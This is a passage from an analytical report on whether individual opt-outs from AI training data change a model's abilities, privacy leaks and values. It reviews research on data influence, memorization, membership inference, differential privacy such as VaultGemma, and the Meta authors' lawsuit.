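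H is also far too large to calculate. For a model with 70 billion parameters, it would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries. The simplest shortcut replaces H with the identity matrix, as if every parameter were equally easy to move, and compares the gradients directly. TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients, and K-FAC approximates it one layer at a time. Many implementations then rescale the gradients to the same length so that a few extreme examples don't dominate the ranking. The resulting scores can rank examples but don't measure how much an answer would change. Ilyas and Engstrom found that even the unscaled predictions from two leading earlier methods were wrong by at least an order of magnitude.

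*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best method for estimating influence depended on whether the task was selecting training data, filtering toxic text or tracing facts. In its own experiments, science and technical text became more important late in pretraining, while other text became less so. An estimate taken from one stage of training may therefore misjudge a person's contribution to the finished model.

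Random variation between training runs causes prediction errors even with a perfect formula. Two runs on the same data produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the examples differ. Ilyas and Engstrom split a prediction's error into two parts: the distance between the prediction and the average result over many runs, and the scatter of individual runs around that average. No attribution method can remove the scatter, because the data didn't cause it. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid it by fixing the starting parameters and the order, so they can study how one particular model would have differed without certain examples.

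For someone who objects to a model that already exists, the relevant question is how their data affected that particular training run. Someone who opts out before the next model is trained needs the average effect across possible runs, because nobody knows yet how the next one will turn out. MAGIC can estimate this average by repeating the calculation for several runs, which takes several times as much computation.

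The effects of removing different people's data also don't simply add up. In the repair example, removing the person who reported 58 changes the guess by −7 and removing the person who reported 26 changes it by +1, for a sum of −6. Removing both changes it by −8, from 30 to 22. Predictions from MAGIC were nearly perfect when 1% of the data was missing but got worse at 20%, because the formula is a straight-line approximation starting from the full dataset, and the real effect curves away from that line.

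Adding up individual influence estimates is least accurate when people's data overlap. If ten people have explained the same obscure repair, removing any one explanation may barely change the model because the other nine remain. The ten estimates then add up to about zero and miss the effect of removing all ten. Measuring the effect of a group's opt-outs requires removing the whole group's data and retraining.

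### Why some individuals still matter

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) gives the main theoretical reason a single example can affect what a model learns. Real data have a long tail, meaning that a large share of cases belong to types that are individually rare. A learner that sees only one example of a type can't tell whether the example is a mistake or a real but unusual case that will come up again. If the learner ignores all such examples, it fails on every rare type that does recur. To be as accurate as possible, it has to fit examples that nothing else in the data supports, and Feldman calls this memorization.

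Suppose a model learns from a million examples, and 100,000 of them are the only example of their type. If each of those types makes up about a millionth of future questions, as its frequency in the training data suggests, together they make up 10%. A model that doesn't learn from single examples may get all of those questions wrong, yet removing any one of the examples affects only about one question in a million.

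Feldman proved his result for classification, in which a model attaches a label to each example. Language models do something more complicated, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. It also doesn't imply that a model must be able to recite a text to use it. Apertus, for example, lost much of its word-for-word recall while keeping its ordinary abilities. But the argument is a good reason to expect unusual contributions to matter more than typical ones. Outsiders can sometimes extract memorized text, so memorization is also a privacy problem.

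Researchers have tested the idea on real text by measuring counterfactual memorization, the difference in how well models predict a document when they have and haven't trained on it. If models predict 62% of a document's tokens correctly after training on it and 45% without it, the score is 17 points. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues introduced the measure in 2021, in work that compared hundreds of small models.

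The highest scores went to unconventional text, such as tables, lists, passages in capital letters and text in other languages. Documents with many near-copies scored low, because a model trained without one version had probably been trained on another. This evidence is about documents, but it suggests that removing a person's data would affect a model most when that person writes about things, or in ways, that few others do.

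Models can still learn many skills when direct examples are removed from their training data. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment that removed every sentence containing phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus. Models still learned to handle the construction, apparently from related ones. In later experiments with nonsense words, models learned from direct examples but not from indirect ones, so researchers still disagree about how widely the first result applies.

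Learning a fact depends more on the passages that mention it. Removing mentions of the people or places in a fact, or replacing their names, makes a model less likely to learn it, though models sometimes recall facts that no passage in the corpus seems to state. Models may not learn rare facts at all. In the 5.6-billion-token corpus that Sindlinger and colleagues used, only 601 of the 7,731 test facts had two names that appeared together more than ten times. A model trained on that corpus answered 3.6% correctly, about what guessing among 30 options would give.

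### How many documents a fact needs

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) measured how accuracy on trivia questions varies with the number of relevant pretraining documents, meaning those that mention both a question's main subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. When the researchers retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents for some questions, it did worse on the questions that had originally had many. Removing the documents made little difference for questions that had few, because the model already did poorly on them.

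This gives a rough way to estimate what one refusal costs. Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. If the same relationship held for every question and didn't depend on who wrote the documents, these would be the losses:

| Relevant documents in the corpus | Written by the person who refuses | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0004 |
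| 100 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 50 | 3 |
| 100 | 90 | 10 |

One more page about a famous event changes almost nothing in what a model learns. A single mention of an obscure event may also change nothing, because one page isn't enough for the model to learn it. Opting out matters most when one person has written a large share of the material on a subject, and the subject is covered well enough for the model to learn it. Examples include the person who runs the only detailed site about a rare disease and a forum member who has answered most of the questions about one old machine.

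Newer and larger models can probably learn from fewer documents than BLOOM, which dates from 2022. That would extend the effect to people who have written less.

### One book in court

The best-known figure for one person's contribution comes from a lawsuit in which thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta reported an expert's finding that a single book changed a model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, a change Meta called no different from noise.

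If the figure means percentage points, it is at most about eight of the 14,000 questions in MMLU, the exam benchmark. The figure is best read as an upper limit on the book's effect. A 130,000-token book is about one part in 77 million of a 10-trillion-token corpus, and the scaling formula predicts an effect far too small to measure on any benchmark. The test would probably have given a similar figure for a book that taught the model nothing.

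Benchmarks also contain no questions about most books. A book with no detectable effect on a general score can still affect how well a model answers questions about that book, as the experiment with Books3 suggested.

Meta argued in its *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) that each book makes an "infinitesimally small" contribution and so has almost no value as training data. It said a licence would cost more to negotiate than it was worth, so no market for licences could form and the authors hadn't lost any fees.

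The plaintiffs replied that this ignores licences that cover many books at once. *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) points out that publishers can collect permissions from their authors and negotiate for them together. It also cites a June 2024 strategy document in which Meta aimed to license 10% to 20% of the text for Llama 4. Meta answered that, according to the same document, no reasonable budget could buy the tens of trillions of tokens that an advanced model needs.

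Meta won in June 2025, but the 0.06% doesn't appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta mainly because the authors suing it had no real evidence that AI-generated books would take sales from theirs. He also held that they weren't entitled to the market for licensing books as training data, so it didn't matter whether that market existed. But he rejected the argument that there would be no market because each book was worth so little. Even if one book was worth too little to negotiate over, he wrote, developers would presumably want to license large numbers together. Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences.

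The judge also accepted that a whole book trains a model better than half of one, which helped Meta justify copying every book in full. Even if each book adds almost nothing, copying whole books can be worthwhile for a developer that copies millions of them.

Rights-holders have since acted in larger groups. Five publishers, including Hachette and Macmillan, sued Meta in 2026 together with the novelist Scott Turow (Fortune, 2026).

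### How negligible parts make a valuable whole

Under the scaling formula, adding up the effects of removing each person's data can underestimate the effect of removing many people's data together. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens from ten million writers, a million tokens each, removing any one writer would raise the loss by 0.0000000026. Those effects add up to 0.026 across all ten million writers. But removing 99% of the writers would raise the loss by about 0.25, almost ten times that sum. The sum is too low because each individual effect is calculated with everyone else's data still in the corpus, an assumption that fails when many writers leave.

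Ghorbani and Zou proposed an alternative in 2019 called Data Shapley, which divides the total value among the examples. Each example gets the average improvement it makes when it joins the dataset, taken over every possible order of adding the examples one at a time. With the ten explanations of one repair, leave-one-out gives each person zero. If a model needs only one explanation to learn the repair, each person's explanation comes first among the ten in a tenth of the possible orders, so Data Shapley gives each person a tenth of the credit.

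Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out predicts what happens if one person opts out and the others don't, so it is the right measure for an individual deciding whether an opt-out would change the model. Data Shapley is better for dividing a payment, because the shares add up to the whole. Meta drew a conclusion about payment from a leave-one-out figure. The book authors' reply is strongest on this point, because one book's leave-one-out effect doesn't measure what a licence for a million books is worth.

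Data Shapley takes even more computation than leave-one-out retraining, because the number of possible subsets doubles with every added example. At pretraining scale, researchers can only approximate it.

### The same million tokens in a chatbot's post-training

A user with a thousand chats of 1,000 tokens each has written, or prompted the chatbot to write, a million tokens, as much text as the prolific writer. If the developer includes all of it in a post-training set of a million chats, the user supplies one chat in a thousand, a share 10,000 times larger than the writer's one token in ten million. A set of a million chats is realistic, since Tülu 3, a post-training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, used about 940,000 example conversations.

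| | Writer in pretraining | User in post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 1 million tokens | 1,000 chats, or about 1 million tokens |
| Size of the training set | 10 trillion tokens | 1 million chats |
| Share of the training set | 0.00001% | 0.1% |

A larger share of the training data doesn't guarantee a larger effect. Most of a thousand ordinary requests for recipes and emails resemble thousands of requests from other users, and the model would learn the same things without them. A small set can have a large effect when it isn't mixed with competing data. In the 2023 LIMA project, a team working with Meta turned a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters into a capable assistant using 1,000 carefully chosen examples. In the same experiments, doubling the number of examples didn't by itself improve the answers, which suggests that a developer who already has a million conversations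 gains little from another thousand of the same kind.

A user's chats matter more if they are unusual. Suppose 2,000 of the million chats are in Welsh and this user wrote half of them. If she opts out, the set loses only 0.1% of its chats but half of its Welsh ones. The model might become noticeably worse at following instructions in Welsh, though it would still have learned the language in pretraining. If she has also rated the chatbot's answers, those ratings could affect the model's values.

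Few people have a thousand chats in any training set. Someone with 20 chats in a set of one million supplies one in every 50,000. Developers also train on only some of the chats they collect, so many users' conversations are probably never used.

Leave-one-out retraining also becomes practical in post-training. The developer can keep the pretrained model, repeat only the last stage without one user's chats, and fix the order of the remaining examples to reduce random variation. A 0.1% removal is well within the range where MAGIC's predictions were nearly exact when the removed examples were random, so the developer could compare MAGIC with retraining. Outsiders can't run either test on a commercial chatbot, because they don't have the chats.

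## Checking whether an opt-out protects privacy

A thousand chats could add almost nothing to a chatbot's abilities and still contain a diagnosis, a home address or a child's name. An assessor therefore has to test privacy separately from capabilities, with a different test for each of at least four kinds of leak.

Extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data. Membership inference means taking a document and working out whether the developer trained on it. Trait inference means using a model to guess things about a person, such as their politics or real name, from what they have written. Information can also leak from outside the model's parameters, through stored chats or documents that a chatbot looks up while it answers.

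| Leak | Where the information comes from | What a training opt-out can do |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Text the model memorized in training | Prevent it, if the refusal arrives before training and no copies remain |
| Membership inference | Small changes that training on the text made to the model | Prevent it, on the same conditions |
| Trait inference | Text that someone gives the model to read | Nothing |
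| Retrieval and logs | Databases, web pages and stored chats | Nothing directly, though at least one company deletes refusers' chats sooner |

The experiments on extraction and membership inference tested documents, books and email addresses, while some of those on trait inference tested individual people. None of these experiments compared one person's exposure with and without an account opt-out, so an assessor has to infer what a real opt-out would do.

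### Extracting text from a model

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard extraction test, in which researchers give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Extraction became a known risk in 2021, when Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-2 to repeat sensitive training text word for word. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training text from various models and found that simple, repetitive prompts could make ChatGPT output some of its training text.

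According to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), Carlini's group later found that memorization is more likely with a larger model, more repetition of the text in training, and a longer prompt. Each repetition pushes the parameters in the same direction, and a longer prompt leaves fewer plausible continuations.

Someone deciding whether to opt out can influence only how often their information is repeated. A phone number at the bottom of every page of a personal website is more at risk than one in a single old post. Secrets are often repeated. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) report in *Position* that one web archive from December 2024 contained about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, 63% of which appeared on more than one page.

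Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, prompted models whose training data included staff emails from the company Enron, then searched the output for email addresses and phone numbers. Because models also generate plausible but false numbers, the researchers checked which ones occurred in the training data. Larger models leaked more personal details, and details that occurred more often in the training data leaked more.

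A model can also produce a passage it never trained on, if the passage is predictable enough. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The study used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the model's training data and 5,000 from articles dated after that data ended. When the model had to produce only 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which it couldn't have memorized. About a quarter of the apparent leaks could therefore have been predicted rather than memorized.

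With 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, or 37 of the 5,000, and almost none of the passages outside the training data. Other websites often copy Wikipedia, so the rate for an ordinary person's posts is probably lower.

The rate can vary widely between books. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. They counted a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any comparable passage from the newer book. By this measure the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and effectively none of *Killer Instinct*, all of which were in its training data.

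Much of this memorized text would never be generated in practice. The minimum probability for a passage to count as memorized ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. At 10⁻²¹, someone would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage at least once. With 100,000 attempts per passage, a person could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. An assessor should therefore report how many attempts a leak takes, because a passage that nobody will ever see does its author little harm.

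The direct evidence that opt-outs reduce extraction concerns websites. When Fan and colleagues removed opted-out sites from the training data, recall of New York Times articles fell slightly.

### Detecting that a text was used

Membership inference can harm someone even when nobody can extract the text. If a developer trains on chats, showing that it trained on a particular message also shows that somebody typed the message into its chatbot. People who have opted out might want to use the same method to check whether the developer respected their choice.

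Many earlier tests compared training documents with newer documents from outside the training data, so a test could succeed just by detecting differences in date or topic. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem by matching 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly choosing one document from each pair to insert into the training data. They used this data to repeat the 50-billion-token training stage that follows the main pretraining of OLMo 2 1B, a small language model. They then compared the result with the developer's own model, which was trained on otherwise identical data.

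The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model. Training on one document in a pair once raised the probability the model assigned to each of its tokens by about 2% on average, compared with its untrained partner. The trained document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so training clearly had an effect.

The signal was too weak to identify most documents. When Banaei and colleagues set the test to wrongly flag 1% of documents that were not in the training data, it caught only 3.8% of those that were. If one document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms. An outsider would do worse, because they would not have the comparison model this test used, which differed only in the inserted documents. None of the tests without a comparison model caught more than 1.6%.

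Repetition makes documents much easier to detect. For scientific papers, the test detected 6% after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the groups with repeated exposures contained only about 100 pairs each.

Short forum posts were also much easier to detect. The test detected 52% of Stack Exchange posts after a single exposure when its threshold was set using other Stack Exchange posts, compared with 5.5% of scientific papers. Forum posts are closer to what most individuals write, so an average across all documents understates the risk to individuals. But this result also depends on the ideal comparison model.

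Collections are easier to detect than single documents because small traces add up. With 13 matched pairs, a test had an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been used, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. An outsider who could repeat the official training recipe needed 14 pairs, while one using only an earlier published version of the model would need 87. A few dozen similar posts by one person may therefore be detectable as a group even if no single post is.

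The test could also lead someone who opted out to wrongly accuse a developer, if their writing resembles other people's writing that the model trained on. Training on the inserted papers raised the model's probabilities for other scientific papers it had never seen, and this increase was larger than the one from including a paper itself. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 untrained papers with untrained Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly concluded in more than 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers.

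The effect of documents inserted in the first sixth of the stage faded as training continued, to at most 21% of its peak by the end. But post-training left 89% of the final average effect in place, so someone who opts out after pretraining can't count on post-training to remove the effect of their documents.

These results come from a model with only 1 billion parameters, and each document was one of thousands inserted together. Text is easier to detect when a developer fine-tunes a model on it, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that membership inference, which tests whether a text was in the training data, often fails on large pretrained models but that fine-tuned models are significantly more vulnerable. Opting chats out of training may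 therefore protect privacy more than opting out the same amount of public text, because developers can use chats for fine-tuning.

A developer could test its own opt-out more reliably than outsiders can. It could create fake accounts, type a made-up phone number several times in each, switch training off for half of them, and try to extract the numbers from the next model. If the opt-out works, numbers from the opted-out accounts should appear no more often than made-up numbers that nobody typed.

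### When one person's refusal exposes someone else

Even if an opt-out protects the person who opts out, it may affect other people whose data stays in the training set. To study this, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted email addresses from the Enron emails into Wikipedia text, each only once. They then fine-tuned models on the text, mainly the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, after checking that the original models didn't already produce any of the addresses.

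Borkar and colleagues tested for leaks by giving each model 25,000 short prompts taken at random from web pages and searching the answers for addresses from the training data. They didn't show the model the text around an address, so a leak meant that the model produced the address in response to an unrelated prompt.

First, Borkar and colleagues followed the same model through training. Some addresses that the model didn't leak soon after seeing them began to leak once it had trained on other people's data. They call this assisted memorization, and in some settings it made up as much as a third of all memorization. Similar names seemed to trigger it. Across 30 checkpoints and 5 runs, 177 addresses showed the effect. When they removed later text that overlapped with the names in those addresses and trained again, all but 10 stopped leaking.

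The next experiment simulated people opting in. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on growing sets of addresses, from 10% of the pool to all of it, without changing the number of prompts. The model trained on half of the addresses leaked 57 of them, and the model trained on all of them leaked 283. Leaks rose about fivefold when the number of addresses doubled, so the average address was about 2.5 times as likely to leak.

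Adding more addresses to the data also made the existing ones leak more. Leaks of the first 10% of addresses rose more than sevenfold when the other 90% were added. In 41 of 45 comparisons between a smaller and a larger set, existing addresses leaked more from the larger one. These figures come from top-k sampling, in which the model picks at random among its 40 likeliest next tokens. The total number of leaks grew more slowly with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the likeliest token.

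To imitate opt-outs, Borkar and colleagues found the addresses that a model leaked, deleted them from the data and fine-tuned the original model again. The deleted addresses stopped leaking, but the new model leaked others that the first one hadn't. They repeated the process, and after the fourth round the same prompts produced no more addresses, though other prompts might still have produced some.

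Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. To rule out chance differences between training runs, Borkar and colleagues trained five models with nothing deleted. In every comparison, the models with deletions exposed more new addresses than these five did.

The newly exposed addresses seem to have been close to leaking from the start. They were already more predictable to the first model than addresses that never leaked, and they resembled the addresses it did leak. Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers in 2022 and called it the onion effect, because removing one layer of memorized examples reveals another.

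So one person's refusal could, in principle, expose somebody else. But the experiments removed either every address known to leak or a tenth of the whole set, so they didn't measure the effect of a single refusal, which is probably far smaller when thousands of people remain. The opt-in experiment also suggests that fewer addresses in the data usually mean fewer leaks among those that stay, at least with top-k sampling. Refusals may therefore lower the average risk for the people who remain while raising it for a few of them.

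The results may not carry over to a modern chatbot. The models were small, the fine-tuning data contained many similar-looking addresses, and the study didn't test phone numbers or medical details. Still, a developer that processes a batch of opt-outs should check the new model for leaks again, including leaks of data from people who didn't opt out. Filtering personal details out of everyone's text would also protect people better than relying on each of them to opt out.

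### Limiting what one person can change

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of training. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset without one person's data. A training procedure M satisfies differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Pr is the probability over the randomness in training. A smaller ε means a tighter limit, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceeding it.

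Suppose S contains all the models that would reveal Ana's phone number. Without her data, the chance of getting such a model is 1 in 10,000, since a model might guess the number or find it in a friend's post. This table shows the limit on that chance if the developer does use her data, ignoring δ:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible chance of revealing her number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
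| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in 10,000 |
| 8 | about 3,000 | about 3 in 10 |
| 16 | about 8.9 million | No limit |

Ana's opt-out changes the dataset from D to D′. If ε is 0.1, the probability of every possible outcome stays almost the same, so opting out barely changes the model. It also gives her little extra protection from leaks through the model, because the model would have revealed almost nothing more about her if her data had been included. Opting out protects her privacy most when the model would otherwise memorize her text.

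S can also be the set of models that reveal Ben's address. Under the same guarantee, Ana's refusal can raise Ben's risk to at most e^ε times its original value, plus δ, so differential privacy also limits the ripple effect.

The limit weakens quickly for groups. If k people refuse together, ε becomes k times as large. With ε = 0.1, the factor for 100 people is e^10, or about 22,000, so a model trained with differential privacy could still change a great deal if a large group refused. The guarantee also doesn't cover what other people write about Ana, because their posts are in both datasets.

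### What private training costs

To achieve differential privacy, developers usually shrink each example's gradient (the change it would make to the parameters) if it exceeds a fixed size, then add up the gradients in a large batch and add random noise to the sum. Since the size limit keeps any one example from changing the parameters much, the noise hides its influence.

The same noise also keeps a model from memorizing facts that only a few people have written about. A privately trained model wouldn't learn from one woman's posts which screw fits the loom's brake, whether or not she opted out.

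When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy, at 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025), its technical report, gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not for each person. Someone who has written a million tokens fills nearly 1,000 sequences, so the proven ε for all of her text is close to 2,000, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy. If a document appears more than once in the training data, each copy also counts separately.

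The model did better in practice than this calculation suggests. Google tested about 1 million training samples with the standard 50-token method and detected no memorization in VaultGemma. It detected some in every ordinary Gemma model, although less in the newer ones.

The loss in ability was large. The first three rows of this table come from Google's report. The last row comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), which had each model write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims in them.

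| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | GPT-2 XL, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. The last row is the most striking because Wikipedia's editors created those articles after GPT-2 XL was trained, while VaultGemma had probably trained on them. Part of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design, but VaultGemma also fell well behind Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same mixture of data.

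Ramesh and colleagues also tested how often a fact has to appear before a model trained with differential privacy learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place, in 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the pretrained version learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, for the model to learn it. With ε = 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even at that frequency. They tested only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

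According to Google Research's announcement of *VaultGemma*, the noise used in private training also makes it less stable and requires much larger batches and more computation.

Fine-tuning with differential privacy is a cheaper option. In a June 2026 talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha presented a workflow for fine-tuning Gemma models on a company's private data with the software that Google used for VaultGemma. A chatbot developer could fine-tune on users' chats this way, ideally with a guarantee that covers everything one user has typed. This wouldn't protect anything the model had already memorized in pretraining.

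Private fine-tuning can also stop the model from learning what the developer wanted to teach it. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on recent Wikipedia articles about AI and then asked it to write about the same topics. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8, which is slightly below the share before fine-tuning. Neither setting gives a tight privacy guarantee, as the table for Ana's phone number shows.

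### Working out who someone is from what they write

A model can infer a person's traits even if their text wasn't in its training data. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested how well two widely used models predicted users' political leanings from posts on Reddit and Debate.org. Combining predictions from several of a user's posts substantially improved the results, and posts on subjects related to politics gave the best results.

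*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that separate details a user discloses in conversations may together reveal things the user didn't expect. A chatbot that remembers past conversations could infer such things even about someone who has opted out of training, because it reads those conversations when it answers.

Models can even identify the author of anonymised posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

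These users were easier to identify than most because they had never tried to hide. But the agent also identified 9 of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had published after removing some personal details, although Lermen and colleagues had to judge for themselves whether those matches were correct.

The models may have memorized some Hacker News posts in training. Lermen and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because in their related experiments the models did much better when they had more time to reason. Even a complete opt-out from training would leave the posts online for the agent to read. Deleting old posts or restricting who can see them would protect privacy more than opting out.

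### Leaks from documents and stored chats

Many chatbots look up documents while they answer, which is called retrieval. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a separate form of membership inference that targets these documents. An attacker sends the chatbot the first part of a document and compares the answer with the rest. If the document is in the chatbot's database, the answer tends to resemble the missing part more closely. The attack can work even if the model never trained on the document, so a training opt-out doesn't prevent it.

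Web search can expose details that hardly anyone would have found by hand. Mireshghallah and Li asked ChatGPT's research tool for the name of a particular person's cat, and it found the name in a comment on a web page. Some websites use details like a pet's name to reset passwords.

Stored chats can leak without a model being involved. King and colleagues found that some developers keep users' chats indefinitely. In January 2025, security researchers discovered an open database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. In May 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve users' chats, including deleted ones, because of a lawsuit by the New York Times. Users who had opted out of training faced the same kinds of risk.

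An opt-out can reduce this risk if the company also deletes the chats of users who opt out sooner. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if the user refuses. It can still keep chats flagged for safety for up to two years and chats the user gave feedback on for up to ten. For most users, the shorter storage may protect privacy more than keeping the chats out of the training data does. Other companies' opt-outs may not shorten storage, so an assessor should check the storage period separately.

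### Text that other people post

A person's opt-out doesn't remove what others have posted about them. Suppose a local newspaper, a sports club and six directory sites all publish the same short profile of a woman, including her phone number. If she runs one of the directory sites and blocks AI crawlers there, the other seven copies remain available to them.

Banaei and colleagues found that the average trace of a document grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. Removing one of eight copies would therefore weaken the trace by only about an eighth. Their test detected 79% of documents with eight copies and 41% of those with four, so she might have to get up to half of the copies removed before the test usually failed. Those figures come from long scientific papers and could be quite different for a short profile.

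Other people's posts can also put her at risk without mentioning her. In the ripple study, training on text with similar names sometimes made the model leak an address it had seen earlier. She has no way to find such text, and no right to opt out for the people who wrote it. A developer could help by removing phone numbers and addresses from all its training text, or a website could let people request that posts about them be excluded.

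### How much of privacy depends on memorization

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers pay far too much attention to memorization. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 48% dealt with leaks of training data and 44% with leaks of users' chats through the provider. Fewer than 8% covered the problems they consider more pressing: inference of personal traits, leaks through AI agents, and the use of AI to gather scattered public information about someone.

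Some researchers call the word-for-word leakage of pretraining text "overrated", especially for text that appears fewer than four times. Newer experiments mostly support this for a single document. Banaei and colleagues could rarely identify a document after a single exposure, and Cooper and colleagues extracted fewer than 1% of 50-token passages from Wikipedia. But 1% of a corpus of trillions of tokens is still billions of tokens, and the risk is higher for text that is repeated, such as a phone number that appears on twenty pages.

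Mireshghallah and Li agree that memorization in fine-tuning and post-training is a real risk, since developers may train on a small dataset several times and may include users' chats. Their count of papers doesn't measure how much harm each kind of leak causes. Some leaks may be rare today partly because researchers studied them and developers responded, for example by removing duplicates from their training data.

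After a user turns off training in a chatbot's settings, the company may still store her chats, its staff may still read some of them, and the chatbot may still use its memory of her. Deleting old chats and turning off memory would address more of these risks, although neither removes what an existing model has already learned.

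## Checking whether opt-outs shift a model's values

Opt-outs could change the attitudes a model expresses even if its benchmark scores don't drop and it leaks nothing. To check this, an assessor has to turn "values" into something countable. Four practical measures are the opinions a model states, its political lean, the requests it declines, and its manner towards users.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured models' opinions in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* with 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries, such as one about free childcare. They put each statement to a model in six wordings, with twelve sets of instructions, and collected 30 answers to every version. A model's score on an issue is close to 1 or −1 if it consistently takes one side, and close to 0 if its answer depends on the wording. The scores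 on several issues together show a political lean.

An assessor can measure refusals by counting how many requests on a fixed list the model declines. A model's manner is harder to measure because the answers need labelling. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 volunteers and used a language model to label them. ChatGPT presented itself in human terms in 47.1% of its messages. An assessor could also count how often a model gives way when a user insists on something false.

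### How refusals can tilt the mix

Removing 1% of a corpus at random leaves the mix of views almost the same. Removing 1% that comes mostly from one kind of person changes the mix, and a model learns from the mix. Suppose group A wrote a share p of a source's text. Group A withdraws a share a of its text, and everyone else withdraws a share b. Group A's new share is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

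If a and b are equal, the share stays at p however much text goes.

In the German survey of Meta users, 76% of women and 55% of men actively opposed AI training with their data, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. The sample probably contained about as many women as men, since noyb found that 4% of women, 10% of men and 7% of all users were in favour. If so, about 66% of users were opposed, which is more than the half assumed in the uptake estimates above and would raise the middle estimate for an opt-out rule from about 4% to about 5%.

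The table applies these figures to a platform where women wrote half of the text. The opt-out calculation again uses the assumptions that 73% of users know about the training and that one in ten of those who know and object completes the form.

| Rule | Women's text withdrawn | Men's text withdrawn | Women's share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 5.5% | 4.0% | 49.6% |
| Forced choice, and every opponent refuses | 76% | 55% | 35% |
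| Opt-in, and every supporter agrees | 96% | 90% | 29% |

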